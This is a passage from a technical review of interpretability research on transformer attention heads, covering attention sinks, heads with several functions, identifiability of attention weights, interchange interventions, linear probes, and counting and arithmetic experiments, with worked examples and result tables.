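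The researchers first confirmed both signs in small networks. In one task, a single head had to reproduce tokens whose vectors lay on one side of a fixed plane and output nothing for the rest. Training produced a sink with a value vector close to zero, and the head attended to it when it had to output nothing. In the other task, a two-layer transformer had to add a rotated copy of one selected token to every position. The first layer attended mainly to the selected token, whose value vector was about as long as those of the other tokens.

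They then looked for the same signs in large pretrained vision transformers, which process patches of an image in place of words. In the largest version of the image model DINOv2, the sinks fell into two groups. One group, mostly in early and middle layers, had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. The other, in deeper layers, had value vectors of normal length and added nearly the same vector everywhere. To test whether the groups also work differently, Fesser and colleagues changed the sinks and measured how much the final representation of the image changed:

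| Intervention | Sink with a short value vector | Sink that broadcasts |
|---|---|---|
| Set its value vector to zero | little change | large change |
| Use a sink's value vector from another image | little change | much smaller change than with an ordinary value vector |
| Use an ordinary position's value vector | large change | large change |
| Remove the attention to it | large change | large change |

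The two groups have different effects, although their patterns look alike. The result for value vectors from other images also limits what "broadcast" means here, because the shared vector in the tested heads was largely the same for every image. It acted more like a constant than a message about the image. In the small network, however, the selected token varied with the input.

A sink with an empty value vector still takes weight away from the other positions, as the phantom position in gpt-oss does. Removing the attention to the sink scales the other positions' weights back up to a total of 1, which changes the representation, whereas setting the sink's value vector to zero changes very little.

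Fesser and colleagues also trained image models with a gate, a learned factor that can shrink a head's output directly. The gate made sinks with short value vectors unnecessary, and their number fell from 0.25 to 0.00 per image. The number of broadcast sinks, however, rose from 0.09 to 3.80 per image.

These results come from image models in which every position can attend to every other. Wang describes a short value vector at the first token of language models, which is consistent with the sink that does nothing, but the experiments do not show how common either kind of sink is in language models.

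### One head with several functions

Even when a head's attention pattern clearly affects the output, the pattern may not reflect a single function. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for examining heads on a wide range of texts and applies it to Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 3.5. One head in an early layer was already known to help measure line width by attending from one line break to an earlier one. On other texts, the same head connects the two parts of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the parts of a long word, such as "interpret" and "ability".

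The head's queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three behaviours, which is evidence that the behaviours are distinct. Luger and colleagues are fairly confident of this, but they have not split the head into three simpler heads and shown that these reproduce the original. A high weight in this head means something different depending on the tokens it connects, but the tokens don't fully determine the behaviour. When the researchers varied the year in a fixed text, the head attended strongly for 1000 to 1986 but not for later years, which they had not expected from its patterns.

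In middle layers, the patterns are generally harder to read. Luger and colleagues found a head that seems to pick out places that do not belong together. They wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as being in one country, though one is foreign. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others.

On ordinary texts, the same head's attention often looked arbitrary. In a text about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase, with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08, while the names of the other 51 African countries gave a median of 0.27. The head was responding to information at the position of "a" that the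 word itself does not contain. Luger and colleagues think they have found only part of what this head does.

A head with a varied attention pattern can have a single function. Earlier work had described another head in the same model as choosing the answer in multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts on which the head was most active contained such questions. Its queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud. The researchers' best guess is that the head has a single, more general function, finding and copying the content that the model is about to repeat. They lack a description precise enough to test on every example.

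### One function spread over several heads

Conversely, several heads may each do part of a job that makes sense only when a researcher looks at them together. Researchers call this attention superposition. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for it by training a substitute for one layer of an 18-layer transformer. The substitute had 100,000 learned features, each of which moved one kind of information between positions. Each feature could use a weighted combination of the attention patterns of all heads in the layer.

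For comparison, the researchers trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. To reach the same error, it usually needed two to four times as many active features. Its features also connected seemingly unrelated tokens more often. Jermyn and colleagues took this as moderate evidence for attention superposition but cautioned that their results were preliminary. We would expect the version that can combine heads to have some advantage, because its features can do everything that single-head features can. This flexibility less easily explains why the single-head features were also less interpretable.

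Functions may also extend across layers. In a related experiment, a set of features trained jointly on the value vectors of two layers needed about half as many active features as two separate sets to reach the same error.

Neither experiment identifies a particular function and the heads that share it. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues wrote that they had no confirmed example of such a function in a real language model. The heads that work together to break lines are not an example, because each can be understood on its own. If such functions exist, changing one head's pattern could have little effect even though the patterns of several heads together determine the output.

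## Must information in an attention pattern also appear in activations?

An attention pattern can affect the rest of the network only through the vectors its head adds to the residual stream, even when several heads share a function. Information that influences the answer through a pattern must therefore appear in activations, which researchers can test with linear methods. But it may appear at a position the researcher does not test, in a form that a linear probe fits badly, or as a different variable from the one the researcher proposed.

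### From the pattern to the head output

At position $i$, a head adds the vector $\sum_j A_{ij}\,t_j$ to the residual stream, where $t_j = x_j W_{OV}$ is what position $j$ would contribute with a weight of 1. If the vectors $t_j$ stay fixed and each weight changes by $\delta_j$, the head's contribution changes by

$$\sum_{j \le i} \delta_j\, t_j$$

For fixed value vectors, an attention head's output is a linear function of its attention weights. A change in the pattern therefore changes the output by the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by the change in its weight. When this sum is zero, even a large change in the pattern has no effect on anything that follows. In the simplest case, two positions have equal value vectors, and moving weight from one to the other leaves the output the same.

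The sum can also be zero when all the value vectors differ. Here are two patterns over four tokens:

| Position | Value | First pattern | Second pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | (0, 0) | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Both give the head output (0.3, 0.2), so no later layer can tell which pattern the head used at this position.

*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu et al., 2019) calls attention weights identifiable if the head output determines them uniquely, and works out when this fails. If a head reads $n$ positions and its value vectors have $d_v$ entries, the changes to the weights that don't affect the output form a space of at least $n - d_v$ dimensions. Requiring the weights to sum to one removes at most one more dimension, leaving at least $n - d_v - 1$. The weights must also stay positive, but softmax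 weights are always above zero, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps them positive. (A pattern with all its weight on one position can be an exception, and a very sharp softmax pattern comes close to that.) The table has $4 - 2 - 1 = 1$ such direction. A head with 64-dimensional value vectors that reads 1,000 tokens has at least 935.

Brunner and colleagues took attention patterns from BERT and removed the part that has no effect on the head output, calling the remainder effective attention. For texts shorter than 64 tokens, it was identical to the original attention. For longer texts, up to the 128 tokens they tested, the correlation between the two fell as the length increased. In BERT's middle layers, the original weights were high on the token that separates two passages, but the effective weights were not. We would expect this if the separator mostly serves as an attention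 sink with a short value vector.

Effective attention can contain negative weights, which makes it hard to read as a pattern. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* modifies the method so that the remaining weights still sum to one, and claims to prove that none of them can be negative. Three tokens with the values 1, 0 and −1 and the weights 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 are a counterexample. The only changes to the weights that preserve both their sum and the output are multiples of (1, −2, 1). Removing that component leaves 0.818, 0.333 and −0.152, which sum to one and give the same output, 0.97. No softmax could produce these weights, because one is negative. We can therefore isolate the part of a pattern that affects the output, but that part is not always an attention pattern itself.

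Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, object that Brunner and colleagues ignored how a head computes its attention weights. When keys have 64 entries, a head's score matrix has a rank of at most 64, and many alternative patterns would need a higher rank. Bhardwaj and colleagues sampled film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens and constructed 1,000 alternative patterns for each. Every alternative needed a full-rank score matrix, which the head could not have produced. But they chose the alternatives at random, and random alternatives would rarely have a low rank even if low-rank ones existed.

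The objection matters to a researcher who wants to infer the pattern from the head output, because it reduces the number of candidate patterns. It does not affect the argument about later layers, because two patterns that give the same head output have the same effect on those layers, whether or not the head could produce both.

### Swapping a whole layer

An interchange intervention involves two runs and usually many heads, so it helps to have one swap that cannot miss anything. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that, under certain conditions, whole-state patching at every position of one layer is such a swap. They measure the output by its log odds $z$, which is the model's score for the answer that the source text calls for minus its score for the answer that the base text calls for. The total effect of changing the text is

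$$T = z(\text{source}) - z(\text{base})$$

Swapping all positions of one layer changes $z$ by exactly $T$.

Everything after the swapped layer depends only on that layer's states, the network's weights, the position numbers and the mask. The states now come from the source run and the rest is the same in both runs, so the network produces the source run's output. This includes any effect of attention, because later heads compute their queries and keys from the swapped states and so produce the source run's patterns, while the patterns of earlier heads have already affected those states.

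Causal mediation analysis separates effects by the route they take. The indirect effect is the part that passes through a chosen set of intermediate variables. According to Geiger and colleagues, this equals the total effect if the input can reach the output only through those variables. A complete layer meets this condition.

The two texts must have the same number of tokens and the same padding, with their positions aligned. Otherwise the position numbers or the mask would differ between the runs. Each block must also read only the previous block's output. *Unlocking the Power of Loops in Pretrained LLMs with Loop Residuals* (2026) describes an architecture that breaks this condition. Some of its layers also read the outputs of earlier blocks directly, so after a swap at one layer they could still obtain information about the base text. In a standard transformer, the guarantee for a complete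 layer also holds for one vector, the last block's output at the last position, because only the final normalisation and the conversion into next-token scores follow it.

Swapping only some of the positions in a layer has no such guarantee. Tanyel and Ayvaz give an example with two film reviews that differ in an adjective and a verb. In the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, swapping the state at either word alone in an early layer moved the answer about half as far as swapping the whole layer, because the other word's state still came from the base text.

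A partial swap can also change the answer too much. On a similar task, Tanyel and Ayvaz swapped the states at both words in another small model, Pythia-410m. Swapping at layers 14 and 15 produced 120.3 and 121.7 per cent of the total effect, so the mixture of states from two texts changed the answer more than the source text itself did. Of the seven models they tested on this task, only Pythia-410m went above 100 per cent. The swap involved no training, so this excess is separate from the one that DAS can add by learning a subspace.

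The result for complete layers narrows down why an interchange test can fail. Suppose two aligned texts lead to different answers, but a DAS swap at one position does not change the answer as the causal model predicts. Swapping the whole layer does change the answer, so the difference between the texts must be somewhere in that layer. Either the network gets the information from other positions, or the information lies partly outside the subspace that DAS swapped, or the causal model contains a variable that the network does not keep at that site. The result does not guarantee that the right variable has its own subspace, because swapping a whole layer transfers every difference between the texts.

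### One vector can identify the whole text

The vector at a single position can contain far more information than swapping that vector would suggest. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with probability one, a language model gives different texts different vectors at the last position. The theorem covers models that have a causal mask and smooth components, start from random weights, and are trained by gradient descent for any finite number of steps.

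For a given pair of texts, the squared distance between the two final vectors is an analytic function of the network's weights, meaning that it equals a power series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that random initial weights have probability zero of landing in. Finding one setting of the weights that separates the two texts rules out the first case. If the texts differ before the last position, Nikolaou and colleagues choose a setting in which a head at the last position puts almost all its attention on the first token that differs, and copies that token. They then show that gradient descent does not move the weights into the set where the distance is zero.

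The proof relies on position information. Without it, a network gives "11" and "1111" the same final vector, by the proportions argument. Two tokens with identical embeddings would also cause a collision, but random initialisation makes this practically impossible.

Nikolaou and colleagues also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts, drawn from 100,000 prompts from web pages, Wikipedia and code, and found no collisions in any model they tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two final vectors was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.620 in the last, far above their collision threshold of one millionth. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also reports no exact collisions in Llama 3 and Qwen models, even with the activations rounded to 8 bits. But ordinary prompts are easier to tell apart than the long strings of 1s that Barbero and colleagues gave to Gemma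 7B.

With the network's weights fixed, the text determines every attention pattern. A vector that identifies the text therefore also determines every attention weight the model computed on it, even differences that cancelled out in the head output. In this sense, the activations almost always contain the information in a pattern. This sense is weak because recovering an attention weight this way could require working out the text and then rerunning the model on it.

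Nikolaou and colleagues recover the text from a layer's vectors one token at a time, trying candidates until the model's vector at that position matches the stored one. With GPT-2 Small, an older language model, this recovered every token of 100 prompts of 20 tokens each. The method uses the vectors at all positions, though, and they leave efficient recovery from the last vector alone to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also uses the vectors at all positions and likewise describes the difficulty as one of computing the text efficiently.

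Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that missing information is not the reason a probe fails. This is fair for the models their theorem covers, but it is little evidence about whether the network can use the information. Geiger and colleagues explain that a probe of unlimited power measures whether a vector contains any information about a concept, while a probe of limited power measures how usable that information is. A failed linear probe is evidence only that the information is hard to read along a fixed direction. Even if the activation at the last position of a middle layer identifies the whole text, swapping that activation alone may not transfer the text's effect, because later layers still read the other positions.

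### A count that becomes a length

In the following three examples, we choose the weights by hand and assume that no other part of the network interferes, so we can calculate the result of each test.

In the first example, a head counts $n$ matching tokens using an anchor. Only the anchor's value vector has a component along a direction $u$, and that component has length 1, so the residual stream at the reading position has a component of $1/(1+n)$ along $u$. Later layers read the count only from this component.

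If a base text has 4 matching tokens and a source text has 9, swapping the component along $u$ changes it from 0.2 to 0.1. Any text with 9 matching tokens gives 0.1, so the network answers 9. The same reasoning applies to every other pair of counts, so the IIA is 1.

A linear probe for $n$ does much worse on the same vector. If all counts from 1 to 99 are equally common, the best straight line predicts

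$$\hat{n} = 60.6 - 250.2 \cdot \frac{1}{1+n}$$

This line explains only 35 per cent of the variance in $n$, and many of its estimates are far off:

| Matching tokens | Component along $u$ | Probe's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | −64.5 |
| 4 | 0.200 | 10.5 |
| 9 | 0.100 | 35.6 |
| 49 | 0.020 | 55.6 |
| 99 | 0.010 | 58.1 |

The count is encoded along a single fixed direction, but the component in that direction changes nonlinearly with the count. The swap works because it copies the component without converting it into a count. A probe for $1/(1+n)$ would be exact, and so would a linear classifier for whether $n$ is at least 10, because the component falls with every additional match. How well a line fits the count also depends on the range. From 1 to 9, the best line explains 81 per cent of the variance.

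The swap would be incomplete if the later layers also used the total attention weight on the matching tokens, which is 0.8 in the base text and 0.9 in the source text. If those tokens' value vectors have a direction of their own, swapping only $u$ would leave the base text's weight in place, and the network would receive conflicting signals about the count.

### A position that becomes a digit

In the second constructed example, a head chooses one of four positions, puts all its weight there, and copies the digit at that position. Each digit is random, with all ten equally likely.

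| Run | Digits | Chosen position | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3, 7, 1, 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Source | 8, 2, 6, 4 | 4 | 4 |

A researcher proposes a causal model with one variable, the chosen position, and tests it by replacing the head output in the base run with the head output from the source run. The causal model takes position 4 from the source run and looks up the fourth digit of the base text, so it predicts 5. But the head output contains a copy of the source's digit, 4, so the network outputs 4. The prediction matches the output only if both texts have the same digit at the source's chosen position, which has a probability of 1 in 10.

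This score is no better than the score without an intervention. When the two runs choose different positions, the unchanged base answer also matches the prediction in 1 of 10 cases, because it is a random digit. A causal model whose variable is the copied digit would have an IIA of 1 at the same site.

A better subspace would not help the position model, and neither would a non-linear alignment map. The prediction requires the fourth digit of the base text, and neither head output contains it. (A real softmax would leave a faint trace of the unread digits, which this example ignores.)

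The network represents the position at an earlier site. Suppose the query at the reading position determines where the head attends. Replacing that query with the source's makes the head read position 4 of the base text, and the network outputs 5, as the position model predicts. A pattern patch gives the same result because it combines the source's attention weights with the base's value vectors. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) found this contrast between pattern patches and output patches in trained transformers that run the same layers several times.

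### A choice that depends on two places

In the last constructed example, the head selects either a left token or a right token. The query and each key are single numbers. The query is +3 or −3, and one key is +1 while the other is −1.

| Query | Keys (left, right) | Scores (left, right) | Head reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | (+1, −1) | (3, −3) | left |
| +3 | (−1, +1) | (−3, 3) | right |
| −3 | (+1, −1) | (−3, 3) | right |
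| −3 | (−1, +1) | (3, −3) | left |

The chosen token always gets a weight of $1/(1+e^{-6})$, or about 0.998. Which token it is depends on the sign of the query multiplied by the sign of the left key.

The base and source runs make different choices in eight pairs, since each of the four rows has two rows with the opposite choice. In four of these pairs the runs differ in the query, and in the other four they differ in the keys. Swapping the query alone transfers the choice in the first four pairs and changes nothing in the others, which gives an IIA of 50 per cent. Swapping the keys alone also gives 50 per cent, because it transfers the choice only in the other four pairs. Swapping both gives the head all of the source's scores, so the choice transfers in all eight pairs.

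The query's apparent effect depends on which pairs the researcher includes. On the pairs in which the two runs make different choices, leaving the base run alone scores zero. If the researcher also includes the eight pairs in which both runs make the same choice, swapping the query still scores 50 per cent, or 8 of 16, but leaving the base run alone now does too, so the query would seem to have no effect.

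The query alone gives no information about the choice, because each of its two values occurs once with "left" and once with "right". A linear probe that reads the query and the keys together can still classify at most three of the four rows correctly, because no straight line separates the two "left" rows from the two "right" rows.

The difficulty comes from how a head computes its scores. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online interpretability series, describes how to write each score as a sum of products, each combining a feature at the query position with one at the key position. This example has only one such product, so neither feature alone can determine the score's sign.

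To transfer only the head's choice of which side to read from, a researcher has to swap the keys but not the value vectors. Swapping the full states at the left and right tokens would also bring in the source's tokens, which could change the answer even if the head still read from the same side.

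## Do linear tests find the quantities that transformers compute through attention?

We chose the weights in the constructed examples, so we knew why each swap failed. In a trained network, a failed swap may mean that the information is at another site, that the network uses a different variable from the one in the proposed causal model, or that the network does not contain the information.

### A task that requires counting

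Grant and colleagues trained their networks on sequences with a start token, 1 to 20 demonstration tokens, a trigger token T, the same number of response tokens, and an end token. The networks learned only to predict the next token, and no token ever stood for a number. These are the main versions of the task, with sequences for the number two:

| Version | Example |
|---|---|
| Single-Object | start D D T R R end |
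| Multi-Object | start D₃ D₁ T R R end |
| Same-Object | start C C T C C end |
| Variable-Length | start V D V V D T R R end |

The void tokens V in the last version do not count towards the number. Training excluded the numbers 4, 9, 14 and 17, and the main analyses used only networks with accuracy above 99 per cent.

The researchers compared recurrent networks (GRUs and LSTMs) with transformers that had two layers and one attention head per layer. The recurrent networks read one token at a time and update a single state vector with each new token, so all their information about earlier tokens has to be in that vector. Some of the transformers had no positional encodings, and others had rotary encodings (RoPE), which make the attention scores depend on the distance between two positions.

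Grant and colleagues proposed three programs that solve the task:

- **Up-Down** keeps one Count. It adds 1 for every demonstration token and subtracts 1 for every response token. A second variable, Phase, records whether the trigger has appeared. The program stops when Count is 0 in the response phase.
- **Up-Up** keeps a Demo Count and a Resp Count, and stops when they are equal.
- **Context-Distributed** keeps no running total. At every step it goes back over all earlier tokens, gives each demonstration token an Input Value of +1 and each response token an Input Value of −1, and stops when the sum is 0 after the trigger.

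All three programs produce the same sequences, so the networks' ordinary behaviour can't distinguish them, but they predict different results for a swap. For example, when the base is "start D T R", the next token should be the end token. If the source is "start D D D", swapping in its Count gives the base a count of 3, so the network should produce three more response tokens before the end token. Swapping in the Input Value of its last token instead changes the sum from 1 − 1 = 0 to 1 + 1 = 2, so the network should produce two more. The researchers scored a swap as correct only if the network got every remaining token right.

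### Recurrent networks carry the count

With a rotation as the alignment map, DAS gave these IIAs for the recurrent networks:

| Network | Task | Count | Phase | Demo Count | Resp Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | Multi-Object | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| GRU | Single-Object | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| GRU | Same-Object | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| LSTM | Multi-Object | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
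| LSTM | Single-Object | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| LSTM | Same-Object | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

In five of the six rows, the variables of the Up-Down program transfer well, and better than those of the Up-Up program. These networks have a count that researchers can move from one sequence to another. This count doesn't behave exactly like one in a computer program, because in the Multi-Object GRUs, swaps failed more often when the counts were large or when the base and source counts were far apart.

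The GRUs trained on the Same-Object task are the exception. In one of them, the state moved along a line during the demonstration tokens, jumped back at the trigger to the start of a parallel line, and moved in the same direction again. Its speed in the response phase depended on the number of demonstration tokens. Grant and colleagues wrote a fourth program to match this movement, but DAS with a rotation reached an IIA of only 0.58 for it. We can rule out two of the three explanations here, because the network solves the task and a recurrent network can keep the information it needs only in the state that the researchers tested. The failure must come from the choice of variable or from the restriction to rotations, and a more flexible linear map raised the score.

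### Shallow transformers recompute it

For the transformers, the researchers tested Count in the residual stream after the first layer and Input Value in the embeddings from which that layer computes its keys and values.

| Transformer | Variable | Multi-Object | Multi-Object with void tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No positional encodings | Count | 0.111 | 0.110 |
| No positional encodings | Input Value | 0.882 | 0.982 |
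| RoPE | Count | 0.127 | 0.124 |
| RoPE | Input Value | 0.800 | 0.935 |

(The paper's table labels the last column "Same-Object", apparently by mistake. Its text gives 0.935 for the version with void tokens, and no transformer without positional encodings reached 99 per cent accuracy on the Same-Object task.)

Count and Input Value have very different baselines. If we draw numbers and positions uniformly, as Grant and colleagues describe, the base and source have the same count in about 8 per cent of pairs, so a Count swap with no effect would score about 0.08, not far below the scores in the table. Input Value has only two values, equally common, so a swap with no effect would score about 0.5. If all the pairs with equal values stayed correct, a score of 0.800 means the swap worked in 60 per cent of the pairs where it should have changed something, and 0.982 means it worked in 96 per cent.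 The contrast remains, but it is smaller than in the raw scores.

Whole-state patching rules out the possibility that Count scored low because DAS had learned a poor rotation, since patching involves no rotation. The researchers replaced the entire vector after the first layer at one response token and checked the network's behaviour at later positions. The RoPE transformers' behaviour was unchanged in 96.4 per cent of cases, and in 94.9 per cent with void tokens. In a recurrent network, the same replacement would have transferred all the information the network carries forward. The researchers needed to test only this layer because positions have no information about one another before the first attention block and cannot pass any on after the second.

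The vector at a response token may well contain information about the count, since the network has to determine there whether to stop. But the network doesn't use this information at the next position. At each position, it works out again from the original tokens whether the two numbers match, so it doesn't carry the count from one position to the next.

### How one head can compare two numbers

Grant and colleagues also analysed a simpler case, a one-layer transformer without positional encodings on sequences such as "D D R R end", with no start or trigger token. Suppose a response token gives every token the same score, and the value vectors have an entry of +1 for demonstration tokens and −1 for response tokens. With $d$ demonstration and $r$ response tokens, that entry of the head output is

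$$\frac{d-r}{d+r}$$

For three demonstration tokens, it is 0.5 after the first response token, 0.2 after the second and 0 after the third, when the network should stop. The network doesn't need an anchor token here, because whether the two numbers are equal depends only on proportions. The scores don't have to be equal either, because a longer value vector can make up for a smaller weight.

To test this account, the researchers changed the sum inside the head. They took the score $s_r$ and value vector $v_r$ of a response token and added them to the softmax average a second time:

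$$o' = \frac{e^{s_r} v_r + \sum_j e^{s_j} v_j}{e^{s_r} + \sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

This has the same effect on the head output as one more response token. In our example, it changes the output after the first response token from 0.5 to 0.2, so the network should end one token sooner. Adding a demonstration token's term should make the network end later. In a trained one-layer network, such additions moved the end token as intended every time. They are stronger evidence for counting through attention than the DAS scores, because they change the sum itself and let us predict how far the end token moves.

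The high IIA for Input Value shows how the network uses the token type, not that it computed a new quantity. Each embedding vector depends on a single token, so the vectors for demonstration and response tokens necessarily differ. Changing a response token's contribution to that of a demonstration token makes the network produce two more response tokens, even though no training sequence has a demonstration token after the trigger. The effect lasts because every later position reads the altered key and value.

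### The effect of position

When there are no void tokens, the position of the trigger reveals how many demonstration tokens came before it. A network could therefore compare positions without adding anything up, and changing one token's Input Value would then have no effect. Void tokens break this link, and the RoPE transformers trained with them had an IIA of 0.935, compared with 0.800 for those trained without them. Grant and colleagues conclude that the networks trained without void tokens relied partly on position. They also found that the RoPE transformers gave surprisingly little attention to response tokens, which would fit a partly positional solution.

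However, positional encodings can't fully explain the increase, because IIA also rose in the transformers without them, from 0.882 to 0.982. These networks can get some information about position from the causal mask, which may have allowed a similar shortcut.

### Why two layers are too few for a running count

Grant and colleagues give a proof that shallow transformers can't carry a state forward step by step. Let the state after token $i$ depend only on the previous state and the new token:

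$$s_i = g(s_{i-1}, x_i)$$

At the start, only position 0 has its state, $s_0$. The first layer can use $s_0$ to compute $s_1$ at position 1. It can't also compute $s_2$, because $s_1$ was not available when the layer read its inputs. Computing $s_2$ therefore takes a second layer, and computing $s_3$ takes a third. In general, the state at position $t$ needs at least $t$ layers. In the longest sequences of the matching task (without void tokens), the last response token is at position 41, so its state would need at least 41 layers, but the network has two.

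The proof assumes that a state can be computed only from the state just before it. But a single attention head can compute a count by combining all the tokens at once. So the proof rules out a counter that advances from token to token, but not a count in the activations. It also doesn't show that a deeper transformer would use such a counter, only that it would have enough layers for one.

Language models have far fewer layers than the texts they process have tokens, so the limit also applies to them. Grant and colleagues suggest that a model can get around this limit by generating intermediate steps that become new inputs, because each step gives it another pass through all its layers.

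*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (Shan, Hu et al., 2026) reports a similar contrast in two pretrained models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, asked to count records scattered through a text of about 10,000 tokens. When the models answered directly, a linear probe at the end of each record predicted how many records had appeared so far, with an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of 0.910 for Qwen and 0.827 for Gemma. But moving the vector at the last record along the probe's direction did not reliably raise or lower the answer. This test used only ten prompts per model, each with three records, so it is weak evidence by itself.

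The models seemed to collect the count at the end of the prompt, using heads that attended to many records at once. Removing these heads at that position changed the answer by an average of 54.5 per cent of the true count in Qwen and 24.7 per cent in Gemma, compared with 4.0 and 6.0 per cent for random heads from the same layers. When the models first listed the records in a written reasoning trace, the vectors for successive counts were much easier to tell apart. Shan and colleagues also report evidence from interventions that the model updates a counter from item to item. So whether a model keeps a running count can depend on whether it writes out its steps.

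### Decodable quantities that do not reach the answer

In the transformers of Grant and colleagues, the swap for a running count failed. A probe can also succeed for a quantity that the network does not use at that site. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, demonstrate this with a task that has an explicit textbook solution. A transformer receives a number $N$ from 0 to 999, a base $B$ from 2 to 30 and a digit position $D$, and must give that digit of $N$ written in base $B$:

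$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

For example, 255 in base 16 has the digits 15 and 15, so the answer is 15 for $D = 0$ and $D = 1$, and 0 for $D = 2$. The formula suggests four stages: compute $B^D$, divide $N$ by it, round down, and take the remainder after division by $B$. The researchers trained three ten-layer networks, which correctly answered 99.83 per cent of test questions that paired numbers and bases never seen together in training.

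Linear probes found all four quantities. The table shows the highest $R^2$ for each and, for comparison, how well a linear model predicted the same quantity directly from $N$, $B$ and $D$.

| Quantity | Best position and layer | $R^2$ of the probe | $R^2$ from the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $B^D$ | digit of $D$, layer 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| $N/B^D$ | digit of $D$, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| $N/B^D$, rounded down | digit of $D$, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
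| Answer | output, layer 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

The quantities appear in the order of the textbook solution, but these results alone don't establish that the network computes the quotient at the position of $D$ and then sends it to the output. The first three quantities were also fairly easy to decode from the same networks before any training, in some cases almost as easy as afterwards. This is possible because a random network also mixes its inputs in many non-linear ways, and a probe on a vector of 384 numbers can combine those mixtures.

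Darade and Thorat then examined what the output positions read from the position of $D$. They first blocked attention from the output positions to that position in some layers and left all other attention in place. Accuracy stayed at 99.75 per cent when they blocked it in the deepest six layers but fell to 35.06 per cent when they blocked it in every layer except the first, so the early layers matter most. Removing a connection can put the network into an unusual state, so they also ran swaps.

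For each base text, they chose source texts that differed in only one of the three inputs and had a different answer. In every layer, they replaced the keys and values that the output positions read at $D$ with those computed from the source run. The queries and the base text's residual stream at $D$ did not change.

| Input that differs in the source | Outputs that match the base answer | Outputs that match the source answer |
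|---|---|---|
| $N$ | 100% | 0% |
| $B$ | 100% | 0% |
| $D$ | 0% | 99.84% |

Only the source's $D$ affected the answer. If the output positions had read the quotient $N/B^D$ here, a source with a different $N$ or $B$ would have changed the answer too. So although a linear probe can read the quotient at this position, the network does not use it from there.

The result also lets us predict what DAS would find, although Darade and Thorat did not run it. In the test texts, $D$ comes last before the output, so only the output positions can attend to it. The vector at $D$ can therefore influence the answer only through its keys and values. A DAS swap of the quotient at this position should fail on pairs that differ only in $N$ or $B$, whichever rotation DAS uses.

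The swap exchanges keys and values together, so it does not show whether $D$ changes where the output positions attend, what they copy, or both. Swapping in layer 1 alone gave the source answer in 67.63 per cent of pairs that differed in $D$ (43 to 81 per cent across the three networks). Information about $D$ therefore reaches the output through several layers.

The researchers searched for a small set of attention connections that could still do the task, to see where $N$ and $B$ enter. They kept about 20 per cent of the candidate connections, counting each layer separately, and accuracy was 93.40 per cent. In these reduced networks, $N$, $B$ and $D$ travelled to the output positions almost entirely separately. The connections found are sufficient, but other sets might work too.

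The network must combine the three inputs at some point, and the evidence suggests that it does so at the output positions. Darade and Thorat did not analyse what happens there. Their swaps show only that the network does not use the quotient at the position of $D$. It could still compute a quotient at the output and take its remainder.

### Heads that matter but cannot transfer an operation

An attention head can pass several common tests and still not carry the computation that researchers attribute to it. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested this on instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The prompts asked for simple arithmetic, comparisons, properties of numbers such as odd or even, and calculations with dates and times.

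He applied four criteria:

- **Necessity:** setting the head's output to zero harms one type of task more than the others.
- **Decodability:** a simple classifier can tell from the head's output which task or operation the prompt asks for.
- **Reversibility:** restoring the head's own output in the same prompt repairs the damage.
- **Transfer:** moving the head's output from a prompt with one operation into a prompt with the opposite operation makes the model carry out the first operation.

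The transfer test is an interchange intervention, and Quirke compared it with several controls. In one, the source and base prompts specified the same operation. If such a source changes the output as much as one with a different operation, the head has passed on something about the source prompt other than its operation.

One head in Qwen's first layer looked like a good candidate for time calculations. Restoring its output at the prompt positions repaired 82 per cent of the damage from removing it, compared with 6 per cent at the answer positions. Quirke then moved the head's output from a prompt that added hours to one that subtracted them. This raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209, making that answer about 3.4 times as likely. But a control that took the output from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338, so the first increase is not evidence that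 the head's output transferred addition.

The other single heads with a strong effect at the prompt positions did no better:

| Model and task | Head | Share of damage repaired at prompt positions | Change in log-probability of the source's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | layer 0, head 0 | 0.82 | +1.209 |
| Llama, properties of numbers | layer 0, head 5 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparison | layer 8, head 11 | 0.95 | −0.210 |
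| Llama, comparison | layer 6, head 4 | 1.04 | −0.015 |
| Mistral, dates | layer 25, head 12 | 1.02 | +0.001 |
| Mistral, comparison | layer 8, head 1 | 0.95 | +0.126 |

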